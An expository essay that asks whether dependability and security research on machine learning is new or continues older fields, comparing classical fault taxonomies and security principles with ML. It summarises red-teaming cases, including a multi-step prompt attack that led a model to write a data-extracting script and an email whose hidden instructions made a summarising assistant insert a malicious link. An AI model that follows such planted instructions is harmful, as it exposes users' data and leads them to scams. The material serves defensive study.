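# Is Dependability and Security Research for Machine Learning New, or an Extension of Older Fields?

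## The question and the vocabulary of dependable computing

Dependable computing is the branch of computer engineering that studies how computer systems fail and how to keep them delivering correct service. It emerged in the 1950s from work on machines with unreliable parts, and engineers now use its methods in aircraft, banking systems and medical devices. Computer security, the study of deliberate attack, developed alongside it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been asking the same questions about machine learning, in which programmers fit a system's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out.

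If this newer work is a continuation of the older two fields, engineers can reuse decades of tested methods, but if it is a field of its own, some of those methods will give them false confidence. Some engineers hold that machine learning is software and that existing methods apply. Others think that learned systems violate the assumptions behind those methods. A third position is that the learned component is new, while the engineering of the system around it is not.

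Karthik Pattabiraman, who works on dependable systems at the University of British Columbia (UBC), asked this question in the title of a 2025 keynote, "Dependability and Security of Machine Learning: Old Wine in a New Bottle or Not?" He gave it at the workshop on Dependable and Secure Machine Learning (DSML), held at the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN). In the abstract, published in DSML's *Workshop Program* (2025), he writes that machine learning has become the number one topic in both the dependability and security research communities, but that few people have tried to place its techniques within the larger research area or to understand what is unique about them. He argues that doing so would help researchers see what is peculiar to machine learning and learn from the older fields' history. He does not answer the title's question in the abstract.

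He also alluded to older problems in the title of an earlier talk, "Slaying Old Dragons". The talk, given at IFIP WG 10.4's *76th Meeting* (2019) in Hood River, Oregon, was about error-resilient machine learning for safety-critical applications.

"New Wine in an Old Bottle", a 2020 workshop paper that UBC lists among the publications of Pattabiraman's group, reverses the wine metaphor. The paper is about N-version programming for machine-learning components. In N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program and the system compares the results. Pattabiraman, Vieira and Elnozahy (2022) presented both sides of the dispute in *AI and Dependability*, their slides for a 2022 workshop. Dependability researchers can offer long experience with safety-critical systems, they wrote, "but, AI is different". In their account, AI has no clear notion of correctness,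 its inner workings are hard to examine, nobody is sure where its blind spots are, and it gives attackers more targets than conventional software does.

The scope of the workshop series has since widened as the technology has changed. The call for its ninth edition, DSN's *DSML 2026* (2026), lists hardware faults alongside hallucination (fluent but false output) and prompt injection (text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction).

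### A short history

The idea of checking one calculation against another predates the electronic computer. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) traces it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. In it, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate and independent computers, who were then people. He thought the check was even stronger "if they make their computations by different methods". The first electronic computers had fairly unreliable components, so their builders used similar methods: codes that detect or correct corrupted numbers, two units whose outputs the machine compares, or three units with a majority vote.

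The mathematician John von Neumann gave these practices a theory. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration" and no longer as an accident from outside. The arithmetic of voting shows what he was up against. Suppose that three copies of a component each give a wrong output with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability

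3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1% this comes to about 0.03%, a large improvement from adding two components. But the component that counts the votes can also fail. If it flips its result with probability e, the output is wrong with probability e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³). With e also at 1%, this is about 1.03%, slightly worse than a single component. A circuit with a single output wire can never be more reliable than the last component on that wire. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires, reading its value from the proportion that are active, and cleaning up the bundle at intervals. Three decades later, Gács (1986) concluded more generally that reliable computation from unreliable parts needs massive parallelism, because information decays wherever a machine stores it and something must actively maintain it.

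All of this arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. Chips of the same design may well break at unrelated moments, but three copies of one program contain the same bug. An input that triggers the bug makes all three fail together, so a majority vote can't correct the error.

The IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, formed a committee on fault-tolerant computing in 1970, and an annual symposium on the subject began in 1971. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) set up its Working Group 10.4 in 1980, which did much of the work on a common vocabulary. Seven position papers on basic concepts were presented at the 1982 symposium. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French engineer, presented a synthesis in 1985, and a book in five languages appeared in 1992. By then the working group had added deliberate attacks to its list of faults, after exploratory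 research in the mid-1980s on tolerating intrusions and viruses with the same techniques used for broken hardware.

Security had meanwhile built up a canon of its own. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and security engineers still teach them:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough to inspect.
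- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: do not rely on attackers being ignorant of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where possible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the rights that the task needs.
- Least common mechanism: let users share as little machinery as possible.
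- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

The eight concern what a component is allowed to access and who checks it. None of them depends on how a program came to behave as it does, which is why they come up again in arguments about language models.

### Faults, errors and failures

The standard statement of the shared vocabulary is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). Its definitions start from the service that a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

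An invented example shows how the three connect. A hospital pump feeds a drug into a vein at 50 millilitres an hour and should stop after 100 millilitres. Its program calculates the amount delivered by subtracting the starting time from the current time and multiplying by the rate, but the programmer forgot to allow for infusions that run past midnight.

That omission is the fault. It stays dormant during every infusion that begins and ends on the same day, possibly for years. Then a nurse starts the pump at 23:30. At 00:30 the program subtracts 23:30 from 00:30, gets minus 23 hours instead of one, and stores a delivered volume of minus 1,150 millilitres. The fault is now active, and the stored number is the error, but the patient has so far received the correct 50 millilitres. The failure occurs only at 01:30, when the pump should stop but keeps running.

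Many errors never become failures. If the nurse resets the pump at one o'clock for an unrelated reason, the wrong number disappears and no one learns that it existed. Redundancy can also stop an error from causing a failure, whether someone built it in for that purpose or it happens to be there. When a component does fail, the chain continues, because its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The runaway pump is a fault in the ward, and a nurse on her rounds may stop it before it harms anyone.

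The chain can also be traced backwards. The programmer's slip had causes, such as fatigue or a vague instruction, and those had causes too. In their 2001 report, Avižienis and colleagues write that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". A developer, a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist may each stop at a different cause. The word "adjudged" in the definition matters because somebody has to decide what the fault was.

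Somebody may also have to decide whether there was a failure. Suppose the pump's written specification never mentioned infusions that run past midnight. The pump has still failed, because failure is judged against what the system is meant to do, and the specification can itself contain faults. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise some of them only afterwards. This view of failure is broader than the textbook one, in which a program either meets its specification or does not, and it affects how well the taxonomy fits systems that never had a full specification.

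The 2004 taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, including whether they arise during development or use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or software, from nature or human action, and with or without malice. Eight two-way choices would give 256 classes, but the taxonomy lists only 31 as likely. One of its examples is an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer until it makes errors that open a security hole. The taxonomy classes this as an external, human-made, malicious hardware fault. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the same chip is a natural, non-malicious fault, though the resulting error may be identical.

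This scheme therefore covers attacks without a separate theory. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it normally depends on a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the external one to do harm. For example, an intruder who sets the pump's clock to just before midnight exploits the missing date.

### The attributes, and where security fits

The original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be ...". A second definition provides a test, by which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Some failures are expected under this definition, and the purchaser or regulator has to specify how many are acceptable and how severe they can be.

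The term covers five attributes:

- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is the continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Security shares two of these attributes, availability and integrity, and adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. The attributes can conflict. A pump that halts at the slightest irregularity is less available, but for some drugs it is safer.

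According to Avižienis and colleagues, the two fields came to overlap as dependability researchers realised that accidents were only part of their problem, and security researchers realised that they had concentrated on secrecy at the expense of integrity and availability.

About half of the tentative definition of dependable machine learning that Pattabiraman and colleagues proposed in 2022 is familiar from this list. It requires a system to meet the specification of the overall system, avoid harmful actions and withstand attackers, which correspond to reliability, safety and security. It also requires that users can understand how the system reached its decisions, that flawed training has not biased it, and that society can trust it on legal and ethical grounds. Transparency and fairness are not among the 2004 attributes. An unfair decision could count as a service failure, but only if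 someone has already specified fairness as part of the service's purpose.

New names are not always new ideas, though. Two decades ago, the taxonomy criticized the "continuing and unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for the same threats and remedies. It compared dependability with three terms then in fashion, survivability, trustworthiness and high confidence, and judged all four essentially equivalent in their goals.

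The two fields' vocabularies have since diverged further. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that dependability engineers treat "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability and "safety" as one special case of it. AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the general goal and "trustworthiness" for the means of reaching and demonstrating it. The fields also use "error" differently. A machine-learning researcher who reports a test error of 3% means that 3% of the outputs were wrong, and a dependability engineer, taking the model as the system, would call those outputs failures. Some of the apparent distance between the research communities is only a difference in terminology.

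### Four means of getting there

Avižienis and colleagues group the methods of both fields under four headings.

Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system. For the pump, it might mean requiring programmers to use a tested library for all dates and times.

Fault removal uses inspection, mathematical proof or testing to find the faults that got in anyway, and then corrects them. A test that ran an infusion across midnight would have exposed the fault in the pump. Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is right, which testers call the oracle problem. This is easy for the pump, since anyone can calculate when 100 millilitres will have gone in. After a correction, engineers repeat the checks to make sure the repair broke nothing else.

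Fault tolerance keeps the service correct despite faults. The system first detects an error and then recovers by going back to a saved state, moving to a new sound state, or using redundant information to work out the right value. A sensor that counts drops and halts the pump at the right number would work here because it does not use the clock, but a second copy of the same program would have the same design fault. To tolerate design faults, the redundant channels must come from separate designs, which follows Lardner's advice to use different methods.

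Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will become active and what the consequences will be. The midnight bug is a minor nuisance in a day clinic but a grave danger in intensive care. Both places run the same program, but the operational profile (the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use) differs, so a failure rate measured in one is a poor predictor of the rate in the other. Engineers also use fault injection to measure how well the tolerance mechanisms work, deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the system catches.

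None of the four is enough by itself. Prevention is imperfect, so removal is necessary. Removal misses some faults and may introduce others, so a careful engineer adds tolerance, but tolerance mechanisms have faults of their own. The taxonomy also acknowledges a large gap in the fourth heading, forecasting. In 2004 many specialists considered it unfeasible to put a meaningful probability on security against intentional faults, or on safety against accidental design mistakes, because no accepted probability theory covered them. Assessors instead looked at how carefully the developers had worked. Conventional software therefore had an unsolved measurement problem before learned models arrived, so some of the difficulties in certifying neural networks are not specific to them.

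### Training, weights and inference

A person wrote the code that determined the pump's behaviour. In machine learning, the programmer writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program that adjusts them.

The smallest example is a model with one weight, w, that predicts the duration of a delivery in minutes as w × x, where x is the distance in kilometres. Suppose w starts at 1 and the first recorded delivery covered 2 kilometres in 6 minutes. The model predicts 2 minutes, which is 4 too few. The training program measures the error as (wx − y)², where y is the recorded duration, and calculates how it changes as w changes. The slope is 2(wx − y)x, here −16, so a larger w would improve the prediction. The program moves w a small step against the slope, say 0.05 times 16, and w becomes 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 minutes, which is closer to 6. After many deliveries, w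 settles near the value that fits the records best on average. This process is called training. Afterwards, the weight stays fixed and the model predicts the duration of new deliveries, which is called inference.

A neural network works in the same way with far more weights, billions in the largest models. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and passes the results to the next layer. The input may be the brightness values of an image, and the output a score for each kind of road sign. A large language model takes in text split into short pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If that program also lets the model's text trigger actions, such as sending an email or running code, engineers call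 the whole system an agent.

*Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 survey, treats reliability and security threats together. It lists malware detection, health care and autonomous driving among the uses of machine learning models, and warns that errors in safety-critical uses may be catastrophic.

Much of a machine learning system is ordinary software and hardware. People write the training program and the code that runs the model, and both can contain bugs like the pump's midnight error. The weights are stored in memory chips, where a stray particle can flip a bit. The old names for faults fit these cases. An engineer can fix the pump by finding the subtraction that ignores the date and including the date. But when a network reads a stop sign as a speed limit, there is no such line to find, because a great many weights together produced the wrong score. Bloomfield and Rushby describe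 the behaviour of these systems as the product of experiment, and their inner workings as too opaque for the understanding on which engineers have traditionally based their confidence.

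## The view that machine learning is software and older methods apply

Lai and Spring state this view most plainly in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written on behalf of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US body that helps companies and public services defend their computers. They argue that AI is a type of software system and that, however powerful it becomes, it "remains software all the same". They want existing security practice to govern ten activities, from design and data management through testing and incident response to the end of a product's life.

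People who hold this view complain that AI engineers have often skipped standard software security practice. They argue, for example, that a program that loads a model file should stop the file from running its own code. They also say that companies should list their models and training data in the component inventories they keep for other software, and that flaws in AI products should get the same kind of public identifiers as other software flaws.

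Lai and Spring also propose an order of priorities, in which problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants a security camera to miss an intruder can design a pattern that the model misreads, or break into the server and change the result. Suppose fooling the model costs $20,000 and breaking into the server costs $1,000. If either would work, a sensible attacker breaks in. A defence that triples the cost of fooling the model then gains nothing, while one that triples the cost of breaking in raises the price of an attack to $3,000. The order of priorities is right as long as the break-in is cheaper. Lai and Spring believe it is, because attackers already have well-practised ways of exploiting known flaws in the conventional parts of the system.

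They grant that some problems will remain after engineers have done all this, and their main example is the input crafted to make a model misclassify it. In concept, this resembles a program accepting input that it should reject, or an intruder slipping past a detection system, but they call it "practically different" from both without explaining why. The drug pump from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its programmer can require a rate between 0 and 1,000 millilitres an hour and refuse everything else. An image crafted to hide a person from a model also contains only permitted values, since every pixel has an ordinary brightness, and nobody knows how to write a rule that refuses it and accepts harmless images.

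### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles applied to models

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) examines how well older security principles fit machine learning, one principle at a time. It covers Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles and two others from their 1975 paper: comparing the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources, and keeping reliable records of break-ins. It follows the example of *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), which evaluated two privacy techniques against the same principles.

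Open design, the rule against relying on secrecy, carries over to machine learning almost unchanged. Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret and only answers queries, an attacker can send the model well-chosen inputs and train a substitute on its answers. The attacker has full access to the substitute and can search for inputs that it gets wrong. Different models make many of the same mistakes, so those inputs often fool the secret model too. The weights may also not stay secret, since an insider can leak them or a customer can extract them from a device.

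Fail-safe defaults fit machine learning much less well. An operating system can refuse any request that no rule allows, but a standard classifier cannot refuse an input. Papernot imagines an insurer's model with three possible outputs: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the record of a patient whose only condition is short-sightedness, the model must still output one of the three.

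The nearest equivalent to a refusal is to withhold any prediction that the model makes with low confidence. A classifier usually computes its confidence in class i from raw scores z, as

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so a threshold of 90% would block the answer. But Papernot warns that an attacker who controls the input can typically change the size of the scores. If the attacker triples them to 6, 3 and 0, the first confidence rises to 95% and the answer passes the threshold, even though the evidence for it is no stronger. A stricter threshold makes the attack harder, but it also blocks more answers to honest users.

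The 1975 principle works only if somebody can write down what is permitted. Nobody has a full definition of a natural photograph, which is part of the reason for using machine learning. Papernot's preferred check finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new input and tests whether they have the predicted label. This is closer to a permission, because the system accepts an input only if the training data support it, but it is still a statistical estimate, unlike an operating system's file permissions.

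### McGraw's comparison with early software security

Gary McGraw, who has worked on software security since the mid-1990s, sees machine learning repeating that field's early years. Back then, hackers published exploits, the press reported each one, and companies fixed the bugs as they came in, an approach called "penetrate and patch". Around the turn of the millennium, security engineers realized that the bugs would keep coming for as long as companies built software badly, and they turned to design. In machine learning, McGraw sees excited coverage of each new attack on a model and little work on the causes.

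In *Expert Insights*, a two-part series for the trade publication Dark Reading, McGraw (2020) ranks seven practices for securing ordinary software. He puts code review first and architectural risk analysis, a systematic search for flaws in the design, second. For machine learning, he starts with architectural risk analysis. In the second part of the series, he attributes 60% or more of the security risk to the data and the rest to the learning algorithm, the source code and other technical matters. The 60% is his own judgement, and he doesn't show how he arrived at it.

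A spam filter that keeps learning from its users' reports shows the difference between patching and changing the design. Attackers can file false reports until the filter lets their messages through. A company that patches will delete those reports and wait for the next batch. A company that changes the design might use a safeguard that Papernot describes, testing every update on a fixed set of messages before the filter adopts it. Attackers can still make changes small enough to pass the test, but they need more time.

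McGraw and his colleagues listed 78 risks in this way. His top five are adversarial examples, poisoned training data, manipulation of systems that learn in use, attacks that carry over from a shared base model, and leaks of confidential training data. All five concern the model or its data, and a source code review would find few of them. The old method helps find problems here, but it does not always supply the remedy. *How to avoid the top ten software security flaws* includes the rule that a program should never assume trust. McGraw later applied this rule to the sources of training data and conceded that machine learning has no good answer yet.

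### How attackers get in

Lai and Spring's ranking starts from what attackers do, whereas McGraw's starts from what could go wrong with a model, and in the early 2020s the evidence mostly favored Lai and Spring's approach. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared academic attacks with those that companies were seeing. Many academic attacks use the same slope calculation as training, but to adjust the input instead of the weights. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from this technique. They then obtained data from a security company whose learned detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything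 in its training data, and in others the attackers had used decades-old tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

Some machine-learning researchers had already reached a similar conclusion. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. But an attacker who did compute gradients might leave no sign of it, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

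Their phishing case also supports the CISA argument less than it first appears to. The attacks were simple, but they worked because a learned model misjudged a page, not because of an ordinary software flaw, so patching the server would not have stopped them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples, "and just as hard to defend against".

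*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's AI products to find weaknesses. In one, a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could upload a malicious video file and make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. The service's engineers used conventional remedies, updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

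Another operation attacked both the model and the software around it. The team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand and computed no gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods or better, and that the best attacks tend to exploit several weaknesses at once. The paper presents five case studies but no overall counts, so it doesn't show how common each kind of weakness is.

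Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 reported vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers checked them and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only through a language model. An earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities contained 11 of this kind.

Two examples from Ma and colleagues show the difference between an old kind of software flaw in an AI product and one that depends on the model's output. In the Transformers library, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it, without the model producing any output. In Langroid, a framework for building agents, an attacker could prompt the model to write a malicious expression, which the surrounding program then executed. Vulnerabilities like Langroid's are rare in the data but serious. Ma and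 colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 had the highest severity rating, a larger share than in any other group they compared.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 in CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. About 1.05% were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain and 0.52% involved attacks on the AI itself. By this count, traditional flaws make up two thirds of the AI-related entries, compared with almost 99% by Ma and colleagues' figures. The totals also differ. Maugeri's percentages work out to about 2,000 AI-related entries over the whole period, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security vendor Trend Micro, counts 2,130 in 2025 alone.

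The standard labels on these records add to the uncertainty because they record the defect in the code and leave out the model's part in reaching it. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that GitHub, the code-hosting platform, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding weakness, which is good evidence for the view that AI is software. Most of the flaws were familiar, such as programs that run attacker-supplied text as a command. But of the 100 advisories they read closely, 18 involved prompt injection and 20 involved a model with more autonomy or wider permissions than was safe. Someone who counted only labels would have missed both groups.

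Some model weaknesses are never entered in vulnerability records. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explains that a CVE entry identifies a flaw in a particular version of a product. The general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions was not introduced by any one version. AVID, a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, had only 40 public vulnerability entries when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) described it.

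These are all counts of flaws, and a single flaw may lead to no attacks or to thousands. Figures on exploitation are scarcer. According to CyberScoop (2026), the security firm VulnCheck identified 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and almost 6% of them were in AI products. The Next Web (2026) puts the number in AI systems at 28 and describes one case, in which attackers chained two flaws in the workflow tool LangFlow to get in and then stole credentials. Intruders have long done the same on servers that run no AI. The total of 28 does not show how many of them an attacker could exploit only by making a model misbehave.

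### Whether software methods are enough

Software methods could still be insufficient for machine learning even if every recorded attack had used an ordinary flaw. Each method relies on some property of the programs it is applied to, and a learned model can lack that property even though it is software. Patching, isolation and access control require only a program that runs on a computer and reaches files or networks, so they carry over in full. A common measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested, the share of its lines that the tests have run, does not carry over. It is useful for hand-written code because a line that never ran may contain an undiscovered mistake. Papernot points out that a neural network is likely to run all of its lines on any input. Testing a single photograph could therefore bring the score to 100% while revealing almost nothing about how the network will handle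 the next one.

"Enough" is also a high standard, and ordinary software does not meet it either. A fairer claim would be that older methods can reduce the risks of AI to the level that people accept in other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect something like this for prompt injection. They believe that layered defences will largely contain it, as they have contained buffer overflows, memory errors that were a leading security problem in the early 2000s. But in the same paper they advise engineers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

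Given that assumption, one way to test the inference is to ask whether an attacker can still make a system fail with little effort after its engineers have patched every component and followed all of CISA's advice. Microsoft's team gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant then includes a malicious link in its summary. The scammer has not broken into anything, and the attack takes about as much effort as writing an email. Here m is smaller than s, so Lai and Spring's order of priorities no longer holds. An older method still helps, because the surrounding program can remove all links from the summaries, though this makes them slightly less useful.

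Restricting what the model can do would not help the phishing detector. It only gives a verdict on a page, so a wrong verdict is itself the failure, however well the company maintains its servers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) concluded that such attacks need new countermeasures as well as existing ones. The company in Apruzzese and colleagues' study had experts review the pages that its detector was unsure about. This catches many mistakes, but not those the detector makes with high confidence, and patching will not change how often those occur.

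## The view that learned systems break the assumptions of the older fields

Software engineers normally check a program against a written design that others can read. Supporters of this view argue that a learned model has no such design, so methods that rely on one lose much of their meaning.

A series of workshops on Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems met at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the call for the 2019 workshop, the organisers wrote that deterministic functional correctness, black-box testing, code coverage and traditional debugging "become practically irrelevant for ML systems". They gave three reasons: machine learning systems are nondeterministic, their developers reuse high-quality implementations of the learning algorithms, and people do not understand the meaning of what a model has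 learned. Reuse matters because if thousands of teams train models with the same well-tested library, the library's code will cause few of their failures, and a programmer who steps through it line by line will usually not find the cause.

The organisers were more cautious at first, writing in AAAI's call for the 2018 workshop only that machine learning needs new methodologies and tools. The stronger wording appeared in 2019 and again in AAAI's call for 2020. By 2022, the organisers had softened their reasons, writing that the systems "may be" nondeterministic and the models "may be" incomprehensible, but they kept the same conclusion. They also invited papers on debugging, testing over time and applying classical statistics, so they almost certainly saw some value in the older methods.

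"Irrelevant" is too strong, since *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* describes how researchers are adapting code coverage and other testing ideas to machine learning. Coverage can count the neurons that a set of images activates instead of the lines of code that it runs. Another adapted idea is mutation testing, in which testers insert small errors to check whether their tests detect them. According to *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* in SEBoK, an online handbook for systems engineers, some conventional checks work without modification. It also cites a 2019 survey in which engineers ranked the oracle problem and the fact that no model is always right as the top two difficulties.

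Engineers in safety-critical industries make a narrower and easier-to-defend claim that existing methods need adapting before anyone can rely on them for learned components. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), written at the car-parts maker DENSO, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae found no widely accepted engineering framework for safety-critical machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, says in its guidance on machine learning that the main challenges include adapting assurance frameworks and the limits of human comprehension.

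Statements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support both sides. NIST's guide to managing AI risks, *AI RMF 1.0*, has an appendix on how those risks differ from the risks of traditional software, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the guide's warning that they are "in many ways unique". But Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said at a recent NIST workshop that AI systems "in many ways are just smart software", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. The two statements are compatible, since each covers only "many ways", so the remaining question is which ways AI systems differ from traditional software.

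### What probability and data add

In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Columbia University computer scientist Jeannette Wing lists six properties that researchers have come to expect of trustworthy computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy on new data, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical conduct. Avižienis and colleagues had already included robustness and accountability in their 2004 taxonomy, though by accountability they meant being able to tell who had performed an operation, whereas Wing means who is responsible for the outcome.

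Her main subject is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a property. If M is the system and P the property, logicians write M ⊨ P. Most proofs also need assumptions about the environment, E, so the statement becomes

E, M ⊨ P.

For the drug pump, P might be that the pump never delivers more than 100 millilitres, and E might include the assumption that the clock's reading only goes up. The proof would succeed, but the pump would still fail after midnight, because the reading drops from 23:59 to 00:00 and E is false.

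For a learned model, Wing adds the data, D:

D, M ⊨ P.

D includes the data developers used to train and test the model, and the unseen data it will receive in use. An engineer can correct the assumption about the pump's clock in one sentence, but nobody can write down everything a car's camera will capture, or how often each thing will appear.

A proof about an ordinary program can cover every possible input value, but no model works on every possible data distribution, so someone has to specify which distributions a proof about a model should cover. The AAAI organisers gave the example of a self-driving car whose models come from a cold country and which is then used in a hot one. Its makers would want P to hold for next winter's roads. If they also want it to hold for "similar" countries, they need to define "similar" mathematically. Wing raises the same problem for a recruiting tool that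 should treat future applicants as fairly as those in its training data.

She also points out that the reasoning can be circular. Engineers may make the same assumptions about unseen data that the developers made in building the model, and then any mistakes in those assumptions carry over into the proof. She acknowledges that traditional verification has a similar problem, because engineers there also have to assume that E and P are correct. She suggests checking D by separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

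Wing's other difference, that learned models are inherently probabilistic, is less convincing as she states it. She writes that the labels on a network's connections are probabilities, but these labels are weights, which can be negative or larger than 1, like the 1.8 in the delivery model. A trained classifier with fixed weights also gives the same image the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The uncertainty is mostly about which images will turn up, so it concerns D. Wing suspects that the role of data is the more significant difference. For the probabilities that remain, she points to logics that engineers of physical control systems already use.

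### Six claims and their precedents

Wing covers only part of what people mean when they say that learned systems are different. The full view consists of six claims, and each has a precedent that accounts for some of it:

| Claim about learned systems | Nearest precedent | What remains new |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour comes from data, not from a design that people can inspect | Expert systems | Nobody can read the result |
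| Outputs vary between runs | Concurrent programs | The variation is deliberate, and many outputs are acceptable |
| Performance decays as the world changes | Lehman's laws of software evolution | Nobody may notice, and no single line is out of date |
| One model serves purposes nobody listed | Spreadsheets | The maker cannot say exactly what each function does |
| A capability does harm while working as intended | Dual-use tools | The model supplies skill, and its makers train it to refuse |
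| A component pursues a goal by unforeseen means | Optimising compilers | The possible means are not on any list |

Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, kept their knowledge outside the main program, as hundreds of if-then rules that engineers had collected from specialists. A general reasoning engine applied the rules, which could combine in ways no specialist had intended. But a doctor who disagreed with a medical system's conclusion could find the rules behind it and correct one. Wing describes a deep neural network, crudely, as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write. A doctor could not trace a conclusion through that structure and correct it in the same way.

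The new thing is a fitted model too large for anyone to read. Learning from data does not by itself make a model unreadable. The delivery model learned its one weight from data, and anyone can see that w = 3 means three minutes per kilometre. In the National Academies' workshop record *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), David Palmer of the Federal Reserve Board relates AI to the older problem of risk in financial models. Whether people can read a model matters in practice. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, the family that includes expert systems.

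Concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, have long behaved differently from one run to the next. Suppose a bank account holds $100 and two processes add $50 and $30. Each reads the balance, adds its amount and writes the result. If both read before either writes, the account ends with $150 or $130 instead of $180. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and four of them lose a deposit. Engineers responded with locks, which make one process wait for the other, and with proofs that cover every order.

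A large language model's output varies for a different reason. The surrounding program usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, to make the text more varied. Developers can switch this randomness off, so nondeterminism is a poor reason to give up on testing. When it is on, two difficulties remain. First, the bank has one right answer in every order, whereas thousands of different summaries of an email may be acceptable. Second, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so unless the program discards unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing, including those that developers most want to prevent. Engineers then cannot prove that the model will never produce such texts, but they can still prove that the surrounding program will never act on them.

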